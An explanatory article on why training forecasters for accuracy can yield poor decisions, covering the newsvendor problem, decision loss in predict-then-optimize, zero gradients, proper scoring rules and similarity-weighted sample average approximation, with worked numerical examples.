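# Forecast accuracy and decision quality: why loss penalties for decisions are hard to design by hand

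## Predictions, decisions and costs: the basic terms and a stocking example

Businesses and public services make forecasts mostly to help them decide things, such as how much bread to bake or which road to send a van down. Many of these forecasts now come from machine learning. People usually train the forecasting model to make its errors on past data as small as possible, then use its forecasts in a separate calculation that picks the cheapest action. But errors of the same size can have different costs. Running out of a product may cost several times as much as having the same number of units left over, and a training procedure that counts both errors alike doesn't account for that difference. Research on this problem belongs partly to machine learning and partly to operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like warehouses and vehicle fleets.

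### Training a forecaster

A forecasting model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A bakery might forecast tomorrow's demand for loaves as a + b × temperature. The temperature is a *feature*, something the baker can observe before acting, and a and b are the model's *parameters*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares parameters to knobs that change the behaviour of a program. Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its forecasts fit past records. A neural network is trained in the same sense, but it has far more than two parameters.

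The *prediction loss* measures how far a forecast is from the outcome. A common choice is squared error, (forecast − outcome)². Training is a search for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the past records.

The loss determines which feature of an uncertain outcome the best forecast describes. Demand varies even among days of the same kind, so a single-number forecast has to summarise a range of possible values. If demand has mean μ and the forecast is x, the average squared error is the variance of demand plus (x − μ)². The forecast doesn't affect the variance, and the second term is zero when x = μ, so the mean minimises average squared error. The median minimises the average absolute error, which is the size of the miss regardless of direction.

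Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how much the choice of error measure matters by scoring forecasts of a simulated asset price on three measures, none of which includes the monetary cost of an error. A statistician who knew the process behind the price forecast its true mean each day, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price was skewed, with a median less than half its mean. The pessimist also had a much lower absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome. In the three most recent business surveys that Gneiting collected, from 1995 to 2007, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error, and at most 10 percent used squared error.

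*Hyperparameters* are settings that must be set before training starts. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on machine learning in physics, gives as examples the depth of a network and the strength of regularization (a pull towards simpler models). Training error is a poor guide for choosing them. Suppose a model forecasts demand by averaging demand on the K past days most similar to tomorrow. With K = 1, the most similar day to any day in the records is that day itself, so the training error is zero and K = 1 always looks best, however badly it forecasts a new day.

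The standard remedy is to divide the records into three parts. The *training data* are for setting the parameters. The *validation data* are for comparing hyperparameters, say K = 1, K = 5 and K = 20, on days not used for fitting. The *test data* are kept aside for a final measurement. This third part is necessary because the best validation result is usually partly luck. If someone tries twenty values of K and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, that loss tends to understate the chosen model's loss on new days. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that calling data a "test set" gives no protection by itself. In its example, someone compares the chosen neighbour model with a neural network on the test data and keeps the network because it did better. That person has now used the test data for validation, so an unbiased estimate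 needs fresh records, which the textbook advises keeping "in a locker until the final evaluation moment".

*Predictive machine learning for prescriptive applications* (Mortaz and Vinel, 2021) describes the usual scheme as guided by prediction error in all three steps. A forecaster can therefore go from raw data to final approval without anyone writing down what an error costs.

### From forecast to cost

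*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, describes a chain in which features lead to a forecast, the forecast leads to an action, and the action leads to a cost once the true outcome is known. In a typical case, a delivery company's model forecasts the travel time on every road from the weather, the hour and the current traffic. A routing program takes those times as given and finds the quickest route. The cost is the time the van actually takes to drive it.

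This arrangement is called *predict-then-optimize*. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, point out that in its standard form the training loss is completely independent of the optimization problem that follows. The same habit is common outside operations research. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), researchers have tended to pick a prediction method for its predictive quality, without reference to a particular decision, and to choose the thresholds for action afterwards. The separation is useful in practice because one team can maintain the forecasts and another the routing, and the same travel times can be used for a dozen different decisions.

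To judge a forecast by its consequences, write g(z, y) for the cost of action z when the outcome turns out to be y, and a(y) for the action that is cheapest if the outcome is y. Predict-then-optimize takes the action a(ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast. The *decision loss*, or *regret*, of that forecast is

decision loss = g(a(ŷ), y) − g(a(y), y).

The first term is what the chosen action actually cost. The second is the lowest cost possible with the outcome known in advance. If a van takes a 40-minute route because of the forecasts when another would have taken 30 minutes, the decision loss is 10 minutes, whatever the forecast times were. Elmachtoub and Grigas defined this loss for costs that are linear in the unknown quantities, as route times are. *PolyStepOR* (2026) writes it for a general cost function.

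Subtracting the cost of the perfect action makes the number easier to read, since zero means that no action could have done better. It does not change which model is best on average, because that cost is the same for every model. According to Liu, this shortcut requires records that show the true costs in full.

### The newsvendor problem

The standard small example is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing demand, and each unit short costs a different amount from each unit left over. The problem seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth asked how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals, though the newspaper version came later.

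Suppose a seller buys papers for 1 each and sells them for 5, and unsold papers are worthless. Each paper short then costs 4 in lost profit, and each paper left over costs 1. On a day with given features, demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, so on about two days in three it falls between 80 and 120. For an order Q and demand D, the cost is

4 × (D − Q) if demand exceeds the order, and 1 × (Q − D) if it does not.

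A seller who knew D would order exactly D and incur no cost, so the optimization step is simply to order the forecast. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, so the seller orders 100. For the newsvendor problem, *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls this approach "fundamentally inconsistent", because more data and a better model only bring the order closer to the mean, which is the wrong quantity to order.

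The right number follows from asking about one more paper. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. With that probability the extra paper stays unsold and wastes 1. With probability 1 − F(Q) somebody buys it, which saves 4. At an order of 100 both probabilities are one half, so the next paper brings an expected saving of 2 against an expected waste of 0.5, and the seller should keep going. The balance comes where

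4 × (1 − F(Q)) = 1 × F(Q), that is, F(Q) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Past that point, each extra paper wastes more than it saves, so the cost has only one minimum. The best order is the 0.8 *quantile* of demand, the value that demand stays below with probability 0.8. With other prices, the quantile level is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two unit costs, a ratio that *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls the critical quantile. On a bell curve, the 0.8 quantile lies 0.8416 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an order of 100 + 0.8416 × 20 = 116.8.

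The same argument applies to goods sold in whole units. In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a seller of ornaments loses $25 for each ornament short of demand and $15 for each one left over, and demand is between five and eight. The seller keeps adding ornaments to the order as long as the chance of selling the next one is at least 15/(15 + 25) = 0.375. The chance of selling a seventh ornament is 0.55 and of selling an eighth is 0.25, so the seller orders seven.

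For the newspapers, the expected cost of any order has a closed form, which Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives step by step. Write z = (Q − 100)/20 for the distance from the mean in standard deviations, φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) for the area under it to the left of z. Then

expected cost = (1 + 4) × 20 × [φ(z) − (1 − Φ(z)) × z] + 1 × (Q − 100).

If we order the mean, z is 0 and φ is 0.3989, so the cost is 100 × 0.3989 = 39.9. If we order the quantile, z is 0.8416, φ is 0.2800 and 1 − Φ is 0.2. The bracket is then 0.2800 − 0.1683 = 0.1117, and the cost is 11.17 + 16.83 = 28.0.

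Rossi's own example allows a check. It has the same two unit costs but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and numerical minimization gives an order of 6.683 at a cost of 2.7996. With ten times the standard deviation, the distance above the mean and the cost both grow tenfold, to 16.83 and 28.0. The printed normal tables in Georgia Tech's *Standard Distributions* give the same results, and also the costs of other orders:

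| Order | Chance that the order covers demand | Expected units left over | Expected units short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| 100 (the mean) | 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
| 110 | 0.69 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 29.8 |
| 116.8 (the 0.8 quantile) | 0.80 | 19.1 | 2.2 | 28.0 |
| 120 | 0.84 | 21.7 | 1.7 | 28.3 |
| 130 | 0.93 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 32.9 |

The seller saves 11.9 a day, or 30 percent, by ordering the quantile. Any order from 110 to 120 costs within 2 of the minimum, so a small error in the order matters little. A worked example with the same 0.8 ratio, in course slides from Seoul National University, rounds up to the next entry in the table. Rounding up here gives an order of 117 papers, and the cost is still 28.0.

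As a forecast of demand, 116.8 is poor. Its average squared error is 400 + 16.8² = 683, compared with 400 for the mean. Ordering 100 is also cheaper on 57 percent of days, when demand is below about 103.4. But on the remaining days, when shortages would be expensive, ordering 116.8 saves enough to outweigh the extra cost on the others. With demand at 130, for example, ordering 100 costs 120 and ordering 116.8 costs 53.

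The forecaster in this example has the mean exactly right, so the 11.9 comes only from asking for the mean, not from bad data or a weak model. The other 28.0 comes from not knowing tomorrow's demand, and no choice of order removes it. Papers use the word regret for two different comparisons. The decision loss above compares an order with the best order in hindsight, which gives an expected regret of 39.9 for ordering the mean and 28.0 for ordering the quantile. The *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* compares it with the lowest expected cost anyone could reach without hindsight, which gives 11.9 and zero. Both versions rank the two orders the same way.

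Accuracy still matters a great deal. Both expected costs are proportional to the standard deviation, so if better features cut it from 20 to 10, a seller who ordered the mean would have an expected cost of 19.9. That is less than the 28.0 expected from the best order under the less precise forecast. The extra cost of ordering the mean also depends on how unequal the unit costs are. If they are equal, the critical quantile is 0.5, which for a bell curve is the mean, so predict-then-optimize gives the best order. If the costs are swapped, so that leftovers are the more expensive mistake, the best order falls to 83.2. Mortaz and Vinel consider higher leftover costs the more usual case for newsvendors and would bias the forecast downwards.

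A real seller also has to estimate the distribution of demand. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, stress that past observations are often few and that a single estimated order quantity does not show how uncertain it is. The records may also be incomplete. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies sellers who have records of stock and sales but not of demand. When the papers run out, these sellers know only that demand was at least as high as the stock, and those days matter most for estimating a high quantile.

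For one product with two known unit costs, training is easy to adjust. The forecaster can be trained with the *pinball loss*, an absolute error that here counts under-prediction four times as heavily as over-prediction, which makes the 0.8 quantile the best forecast. Mortaz and Vinel accept that a person can set such a penalty by hand in this case, but they expect careful design to be hard in general because the relation between predictions, decisions and costs can be complicated, as it is when many forecasts feed one decision under constraints. They offer this as an observation, without proof. This raises the questions of how knowledge of costs should enter training, and whether it should come from a person who writes a penalty or a procedure that works from the decision problem itself.

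## Why a smaller forecast error can lead to a worse decision

The newspaper seller lost money by ordering the mean demand, despite knowing it exactly. Losses also arise when the mean is the right thing to forecast, because real models get it slightly wrong and some mistakes matter more than others. Liu shows this with two routes between the same places. One route always costs 1. The other has a random cost that depends on a feature x, such as the weather, which ranges from 0 to 8. Its expected cost starts above 1 and drops below 1 at about x = 1, so a traveller should switch to it there.

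A least-squares line through the data fits well, but it doesn't drop below 1 until about x = 4. A traveller who relies on it takes the fixed route for every x between 1 and 4, even though the other route is better on average. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses 1 in the right place, so a traveller who relies on it chooses almost perfectly.

Squared error gives a miss at x = 7 the same weight as an equal miss at x = 1. A straight line can't match a curve everywhere, so the best overall fit can be poor near x = 1, the only place where the choice is in doubt. Liu points out that observations beyond x = 4 mostly improve the fit where the decision is already clear. Adding 5 to every cost below x = 1 would change the data drastically but not the best rule.

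Elmachtoub and Grigas have a similar example with 20 observations, in which the costs of both routes curve with x and the modeller fits a straight line to each. The traveller switches routes where the two lines cross. The least-squares lines run close to the data but cross far from the point where the traveller should switch. Any pair of lines that crosses between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, with the better route's line lower on each side, gives the best route for all 20 observations, but the pair they plot looks nothing like the data. They suggest that mixing the decision loss with squared error would give more sensible-looking lines.

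In both examples, a perfect forecast of the expected costs would lead to the best choice at every x. The conflict arises because the model is misspecified, meaning that no straight line matches the process that generated the data.

### Cones and decision boundaries

Suppose a motorway will take 30 minutes and a back road 40. A driver who forecasts 10 minutes for the motorway and 80 for the back road correctly takes the motorway, although the forecasts are off by 20 and 40 minutes. A driver who forecasts 36 and 35 is off by only 6 and 5 minutes, but takes the back road and loses 10 minutes.

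If we plot each pair of forecasts as a point, with the motorway's time across and the back road's time upwards, the line of equal times runs diagonally from the origin. Above it the driver takes the motorway, and below it the back road. Every problem with a linear cost has a map like this. Let c be the list of unknown unit costs, such as the minutes for each stretch of road, and let w be the action, with a 1 for each stretch the route uses and a 0 for the rest. The total cost c·w is the sum of each unit cost times its quantity. If the set S of allowed actions has flat sides, one of its corners w₁, …, wₘ is always among the cheapest actions. The cost lists for which corner j is cheapest form the region

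Nⱼ = {c : c·wⱼ ≤ c·wₖ for every k}.

Each region is a *cone*, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Together the cones cover every possible forecast. Liu notes that the same map exists for whole-number decisions, such as which items to pack, because there are still finitely many candidates.

A forecast in the same cone as the true costs leads to the right action, however far from the truth it is. Errors matter only when they carry the forecast over a boundary. If wⱼ is the cheapest action under the forecast ĉ, the distance from ĉ to the nearest boundary is

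the smallest value, over all k ≠ j, of ĉ·(wₖ − wⱼ) / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of its summed squares. The top of the fraction is how much more expensive the alternative looks, and the bottom is how much the two actions differ. For the true times of 30 and 40, the distance is 10/√2 = 7.07. Any forecast within 7.07 of the truth therefore leads to the motorway. The forecast of 36 and 35 has an error of length 7.81, and it lies just across the boundary.

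Liu uses this distance to decide when to stop collecting data. Once a forecast's uncertainty is smaller than its distance to the boundary, more data can make the forecast more accurate but can't change the action.

### Properties of the decision loss

Write w*(ĉ) for the action that is cheapest under the forecast ĉ. With a linear cost, the decision loss is

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

Unlike squared error, the decision loss stays the same when all the forecasts are multiplied by the same positive number, and it grows by the same factor as the actual values when those are multiplied. A driver who expects two roads to take 60 and 80 minutes chooses as well as one who expects 30 and 40. If both roads actually take twice as long, the wrong choice wastes 20 minutes instead of 10.

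The loss is also asymmetric, so it can change when we swap forecast and truth. Suppose the forecasts are 36 minutes for the motorway and 35 for the back road, and the true times are 30 and 40. The driver takes the back road, and the loss is 10 minutes. If we swap forecast and truth, the driver takes the motorway in 36 minutes when the back road would have taken 35, and the loss is 1 minute. The squared error is 61 in both cases.

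When a forecast makes several actions tie for best, Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the driver picks the one that turns out worst. If they assumed the driver picked the best one, a model could score perfectly by always forecasting zero for every cost, because all actions would then tie.

There is still a link to forecast accuracy, because the forecast error limits how large the decision loss can be. To prove this, add and subtract ĉ in the definition:

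ℓ(ĉ, c) = (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) + ĉ·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).

The last term is never positive, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest action under ĉ. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

ℓ(ĉ, c) ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ × ‖w*(ĉ) − w*(c)‖ ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ × diam(S),

where diam(S) is the greatest distance between two allowed actions. With two roads, the actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 = 1.41 apart. For the forecast of 36 and 35, the two terms are 11 and −1, which add up to the loss of 10, and the bound is 11.0.

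| Forecast (motorway, back road) | Length of error | Road taken | Decision loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40 (the true times) | 0 | motorway | 0 | 0 |
| 33, 37.5 | 3.9 | motorway | 0 | 5.5 |
| 36, 35 | 7.8 | back road | 10 | 11.0 |
| 42, 30 | 15.6 | back road | 10 | 22.1 |
| 10, 80 | 44.7 | motorway | 0 | 63.2 |
| 60, 80 | 50.0 | motorway | 0 | 70.7 |

The bound means that a perfect forecast always gives a perfect decision, and that a nearly perfect forecast can't cause a large loss unless the allowed actions are far apart, as they often are when a decision has many parts. Suppose two routes have 40 stretches of road each and take 80 and 119 minutes. If the forecast is half a minute too high on every stretch of the faster route and half a minute too low on every stretch of the slower one, the forecast totals are 100 and 99 minutes. The driver then takes the slower route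 and loses 39 minutes, close to the bound of 40, although the error has a length of only 4.5.

The forecasts in the second, third and fourth rows of the table are all wrong in the same direction, by different amounts. Liu proves that with a linear cost the decision loss never falls as a forecast moves further from the truth along a fixed direction, so shrinking every error in the same proportion can't make a decision worse. But a new model usually changes the direction of the errors as well as their size. The forecast of 10 and 80 is too low for the motorway and too high for the back road, yet it leads to the right road. The forecast of 36 and 35 is more accurate, but its errors are in the opposite direction and it leads to the wrong road.

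The converse of the bound is false, because a poor forecast can still lead to a perfect decision. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, give an example in which a single unit cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Every forecast of 1 or more leads to the best action and also minimises a widely used surrogate loss, a smoother function that people minimise in place of the decision loss. Training on that surrogate therefore doesn't favour a forecast of 1.5, the true mean, over a forecast of 1,000.

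This matters if somebody reuses the forecast. Suppose a third road opens and is known to take 25 minutes. A driver who expects the motorway to take 10 minutes stays on it and loses 5 minutes. The forecast of 36 and 35 minutes, which used to lead to the wrong road, now leads to the right one. Xu and colleagues treat harm from reuse as a hypothesis to test in each application, because their theory covers what training identifies but doesn't guarantee that a forecast will transfer well.

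### Why the gradient is usually zero

People usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*. They calculate how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter (the *gradient*) and then adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This works poorly with the decision loss of a linear problem. If we hold the motorway forecast at 36 and vary the forecast for the back road, the loss is 10 for any value below 36 and zero for any value above it. A driver with a forecast of 20 for the back road is making a 10-minute mistake, but raising the forecast to 20.1 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the forecast.

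The same is true for any number of actions, since the loss is constant inside each cone. Averaging over many possible outcomes doesn't help, because the expected loss still depends on the forecast only through the action. Liu shows that its gradient is also zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas add that ordinary two-way classification, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, is a special case of the decision loss. Minimising the number of classification errors directly is already computationally hard in many cases.

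A forecast with a smaller error can lead to a worse decision if it changes how the options compare. Suppose two power plants must produce 10 units between them. Producing z units at a plant costs z²/2 + cz, and the true c is the same for both, so the best plan is 5 units each. If the forecast of c is too high by 5 at both plants, the plan is still 5 and 5, and the decision loss is zero. If the forecast is too high by 1 at one plant and too low by 1 at the other, the plan becomes 4 and 6, which costs 1 more than the best plan. The second forecast leads to the worse plan even though its summed squared error is only 2, compared with 50 for the first.

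Only the difference between the two errors affects the plan. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, prove a general version of this result for problems with a smoothly curved cost. As long as the same constraints stay binding, they obtain the gradient of the decision loss by scaling the forecast error according to the curvature of the cost, so that errors count for more where the cost is flatter, and removing the part that can't change the action, such as the shared error of 5. They conclude that accuracy and decision quality don't inherently conflict, because the gradient of squared error already contains the information needed for the decision, mixed with irrelevant information.

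Even with curved costs, the gradient can be zero when enough constraints bind. Suppose one plant can produce at most 8 units, and the forecast makes it look 10 per unit cheaper than the other. The plan would give it all 10 units if there were no limit, but instead gives it 8 and the other plant 2, which costs 9 more than the best plan. A slightly better forecast leads to exactly the same plan. *You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) proves that this can happen in convex problems generally. Each binding constraint removes a direction in which the action could respond, so zero gradients are especially likely in problems with many constraints. Most of the known remedies smooth the problem or minimise a surrogate loss.

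### When a forecast of the mean is enough

So far each example has compared a forecast with a single set of true costs, but a forecaster usually faces a distribution of possible costs. For a linear cost, this adds little difficulty. The expected cost of an action w is E[c·w] = E[c]·w, so the best action depends only on the mean of the distribution.

Write μ for the mean of c and R(ĉ) for the expected decision loss of a forecast. Liu shows that

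R(ĉ) − R(μ) = ℓ(ĉ, μ).

The extra expected loss from forecasting ĉ instead of the mean is therefore the decision loss we would get if the mean were the true cost. The bound also applies to this extra loss, so as a model's forecasts approach the mean, its decisions approach the best possible.

The remaining loss, R(μ), comes from not knowing the outcome, like the 28.0 that the newspaper seller could not avoid. Suppose the motorway takes 20 or 50 minutes with equal probability and the back road always takes 40. The motorway is the right choice because it averages 35 minutes, but a driver who knew the motorway time in advance would average 30, which is 5 minutes less.

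Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, point out that the mean is enough when the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity, even if the cost is curved in the action. In the power-plant example, the cost contains z², but the unknown c enters only as cz, so the mean of c is enough. The argument also requires that the constraints are known in advance and that the action is fixed before the costs are revealed.

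### When the mean is not enough

The mean gave the wrong order because a shortage and a surplus have different unit costs, which makes the newsvendor cost nonlinear in demand. Portfolio choice is another example from Liu's tutorial. A risk-averse investor cares about the variance of the portfolio's return, which depends on the squares and products of the shares' uncertain returns. Two shares with the same expected return look identical in a forecast of the mean, even if one is far more volatile.

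Uncertain constraints cause a different problem, because a plan that satisfies them for the expected values may often violate them for the actual values. If a van can carry 100 kilograms and its load is expected to weigh exactly 100, with errors equally likely in either direction, the van will be overloaded on about half of all days. *PolyStepOR* treats a packing problem in which the item values and the capacity are known but the weights are not. If the selected items prove too heavy once the true weights are known, the selection has to be corrected, and the decision loss includes both the value given up and a penalty for the correction.

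A mean forecast can also mislead when a decision can wait until more is known. Suppose that tomorrow's toll will be 20 on the northern road and 40 on the southern one, or the other way round, with equal probability. A haulier can commit to a road today or pay 5 for the right to choose tomorrow. Choosing tomorrow costs 20 + 5 = 25, while committing today costs 30 on average. But the mean forecast is 30 for each road, which makes the right to choose look worthless. In general, choosing the cheapest option once the costs are known costs no more on average than committing beforehand to the option with the lowest average cost. The difference is what the haulier gains by waiting, before the fee.

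Every linear program has a *dual*, a companion problem with the same optimal value, in which the limits on the constraints become coefficients of the objective. Taking the dual therefore turns an uncertain limit into an uncertain cost, but Liu warns against concluding that the mean is then enough. The solution of the dual changes with the outcome, just as the haulier's choice of road does, so we still can't replace the outcomes with their average.

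Sometimes forecasting a single number other than the mean leads to the best decision. Cristian and colleagues show that this is always possible in problems where the best action for a known outcome is the outcome itself, as when a seller who knows demand stocks exactly that amount. The forecaster can report d, the action with the lowest expected cost under the full distribution, and the optimisation step will return d. For the newspaper seller, d was 116.8. But d depends on costs as well as demand, so a forecaster can't aim for it without knowing what the errors cost, and d changes when prices change.

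### Problems with no suitable single-number forecast

For some decisions, no set of single-number forecasts, one for each uncertain quantity, leads to the best action, even if the forecaster knows the costs. Er and Liu (2025) prove this in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* for a problem in which a manager buys capacity before knowing demand and assigns customers to it afterwards.

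Their example has two types of customer and three kinds of capacity. One kind serves only the first type, another serves only the second type, and a flexible kind serves both but costs more per unit than either of the others. Demand is either three customers of the first type and none of the second, or the reverse, with equal probability. Covering both cases costs 18 with three flexible units and 27 with three units of each specialised kind.

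Now suppose that the manager plans from a single forecast for each type of customer, treating both numbers as certain. Specialised capacity is always cheaper for a known number of customers, so the plan never includes flexible units, whatever the forecasts are. The mean forecast is 1.5 customers of each type, so the manager buys 1.5 units of each specialised kind for 13.5. Each unserved customer costs another 30 or 32, depending on type, which brings the expected total cost to 60. The best pair of forecasts is three customers of each type, which leads to a plan that costs 27, still 50 percent more than the best plan.

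Er and Liu also give the exact condition for a suitable forecast to exist whatever the distribution of demand. Every kind of capacity that is ever worth buying must be the cheapest option for at least one type of customer it can serve, and must cost no more than leaving that customer unserved. Flexible capacity often fails this test because its value comes from covering uncertain demand, and a single forecast treats demand as known. The condition also typically fails when there are more kinds of capacity than types of customer, since two forecast numbers usually can't determine three capacity levels. But in very large systems, planning from the mean leads to the same capacity decision as planning from the full distribution, provided average demand grows while its variance stays bounded.

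Separate distributions for the two types of customer would not be enough in the example either, because the manager also has to know how the two demands vary together. Each type is equally likely to have zero or three customers. If both types always arrived together, those distributions would not change, but the best plan would be three units of each specialised kind.

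## The case for forecasting the whole distribution first and deciding afterwards

In Er and Liu's capacity problem, the best plan is the three flexible units, and no pair of single-number forecasts could lead the manager to it. The manager would find it by giving each of the two scenarios a probability of one half and comparing the plans' average costs.

The same calculation works for any decision that doesn't change the outcome. Given the distribution of outcomes for today's features, the expected cost of an action z is the average of g(z, y) over that distribution, and the best action is the one with the lowest average. On this view, the newspaper seller was right to train for accuracy but went wrong by keeping only the mean and discarding the spread. The forecaster should estimate the whole distribution as accurately as the data allow, and costs should enter only when the optimization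 step chooses an action.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

To train such a forecaster, we need a loss that compares a whole distribution with the one outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the standard solution. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution P when the outcome is y, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes really follow Q. The scoring rule S is *proper* if

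S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0.7. With the absolute error |p − y|, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and the forecaster would minimize it by claiming that rain is certain.

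For a quantity such as demand, one strictly proper choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting distributions. Meteorologists mostly use the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier scores for all events of the form "the outcome is at most x":

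CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This score is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Training on it therefore amounts to training for every possible newsvendor at once, with equal weight on each critical quantile.

With unlimited data and a model family that contains the truth, all strictly proper scores lead to the same forecast. They can still rank two imperfect forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, and more data won't remove the difference. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.1, one forecaster says 0.01 and another says 0.25. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.098 against 0.113), but the second has the better expected logarithmic score (0.40 against 0.47).

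Which forecast is more useful depends on what it is for. If sandbags cost 5 and prevent damage of 100, they are worth buying whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.05, so only the second forecast leads to the right choice. If they cost 20, the threshold rises to 0.2, and only the first forecast does. Waghmare and Ziegel advise choosing the score with the application in mind. So when forecasts are imperfect, costs can still matter in training through the choice of score.

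### Weighting past cases by similarity

A forecast distribution can be a formula or just a list of past outcomes. *Sample average approximation* uses such a list directly, choosing the action with the lowest average cost over the list. For the newspaper seller, that means ordering the 0.8 quantile of past demand. The method accounts for the spread of demand but doesn't use features such as the weather, so the seller would order the same number of papers in a heatwave and a snowstorm.

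Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, keep the averaging but give more weight to the past cases that most resemble today. The decision maker observes today's features x, gives each past case i a weight wᵢ(x) according to how similar its features are, and then picks

the action z that minimizes w₁(x) g(z, y₁) + … + w_N(x) g(z, y_N),

where y₁, …, y_N are the past outcomes. In the nearest-neighbour version, the k most similar cases each have weight 1/k and all others have weight zero.

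Suppose demand on the seven days most like today was 84, 92, 97, 103, 109, 118 and 131 papers. If each paper short costs 4 and each paper left over costs 1, ordering 118 would have cost an average of 22.4 a day, the lowest of any order. Ordering the mean, 104.9, would have cost 31.0. A conventional nearest-neighbour forecaster finds the same seven days but outputs only their mean demand.

Bertsimas and Kallus also take weights from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the past cases into bins by their features, so that the outcomes within a bin are similar. In each tree, the past cases in the same bin as today's case share the weight equally, and the final weights are averages over all the trees. The trees are built to predict well, without reference to costs. Bertsimas and Kallus think building them around costs would be too slow for all but the simplest problems.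 One can still use decision cost to choose the value of k and similar settings.

Their main simulated test is a shipment problem with five warehouses and twelve locations. A planner decides how much to stock at each warehouse before knowing demand, then ships the goods and can make more at the last minute at a higher unit cost. Three features help predict demand. With fewer than about 64 records, there were too few similar cases to learn from, so plain sample averaging did better than every weighted method except the random forest version, which did at least as well.

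With more records, plain sample averaging soon stopped improving because it doesn't use the features. Planning from a random forest's point forecast also soon stopped improving, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. The weighted methods kept improving until they reached the lowest expected cost possible with those features.

Bertsimas and Kallus prove that this happens in general for the nearest-neighbour version under mild conditions, as long as k grows with the number of records N but more slowly, for example like √N. They do not prove this for trees and forests.

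They define a *coefficient of prescriptiveness* to measure how much the features help. It is 0 for a method that does no better than plain sample averaging and 1 for one that matches perfect foresight. In the shipment problem, the best methods approached 0.46, although the features explained only 16 percent of the variance in demand. In a version of the problem where demand was almost perfectly predictable, the point forecast beat most of the weighted methods, as one would expect with so little uncertainty.

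They also applied the random forest version to a company that supplies films on disc to about 50,000 shops. Shelf space is limited, so the best plan stocks every title in a shop up to the same quantile of its demand. The right quantile level depends on the demand distributions of all the titles together and changes from week to week, so nobody could fix it in advance in a pinball loss.

Bertsimas and Kallus used past records to replay 150 weeks of stocking decisions, making each one with only earlier data. Their method scored 0.88, averaged over nearly 20,000 locations. At four shops that they describe in detail, it scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while a plan based on point forecasts scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Because sales records hide unmet demand, they cut the shelf space to a quarter of its real size, so that the titles in the replay rarely had more demand than the records showed.

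### Reusing a forecast when costs change

Keeping costs out of training also makes a forecast easier to reuse. Suppose the newspaper seller has a model trained with the pinball loss to output the 0.8 quantile, 116.8. The supplier then starts offering extra papers during the day for 2 each instead of 1. A shortage now costs 1 instead of 4, and demand hasn't changed. The old model still recommends 116.8, with an expected cost of

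(1 + 1) × 20 × 0.1116 + 1 × 16.83 = 21.3.

With the full distribution, the seller works out that the critical quantile is now 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and orders 100, at an expected cost of 16.0. The same forecast also serves for other costs:

| Shortage cost | Leftover cost | Expected cost of ordering 116.8 | Best order from the distribution | Expected cost of that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 28.0 | 116.8 | 28.0 |
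| 1 | 1 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 39.2 | 125.6 | 35.1 |
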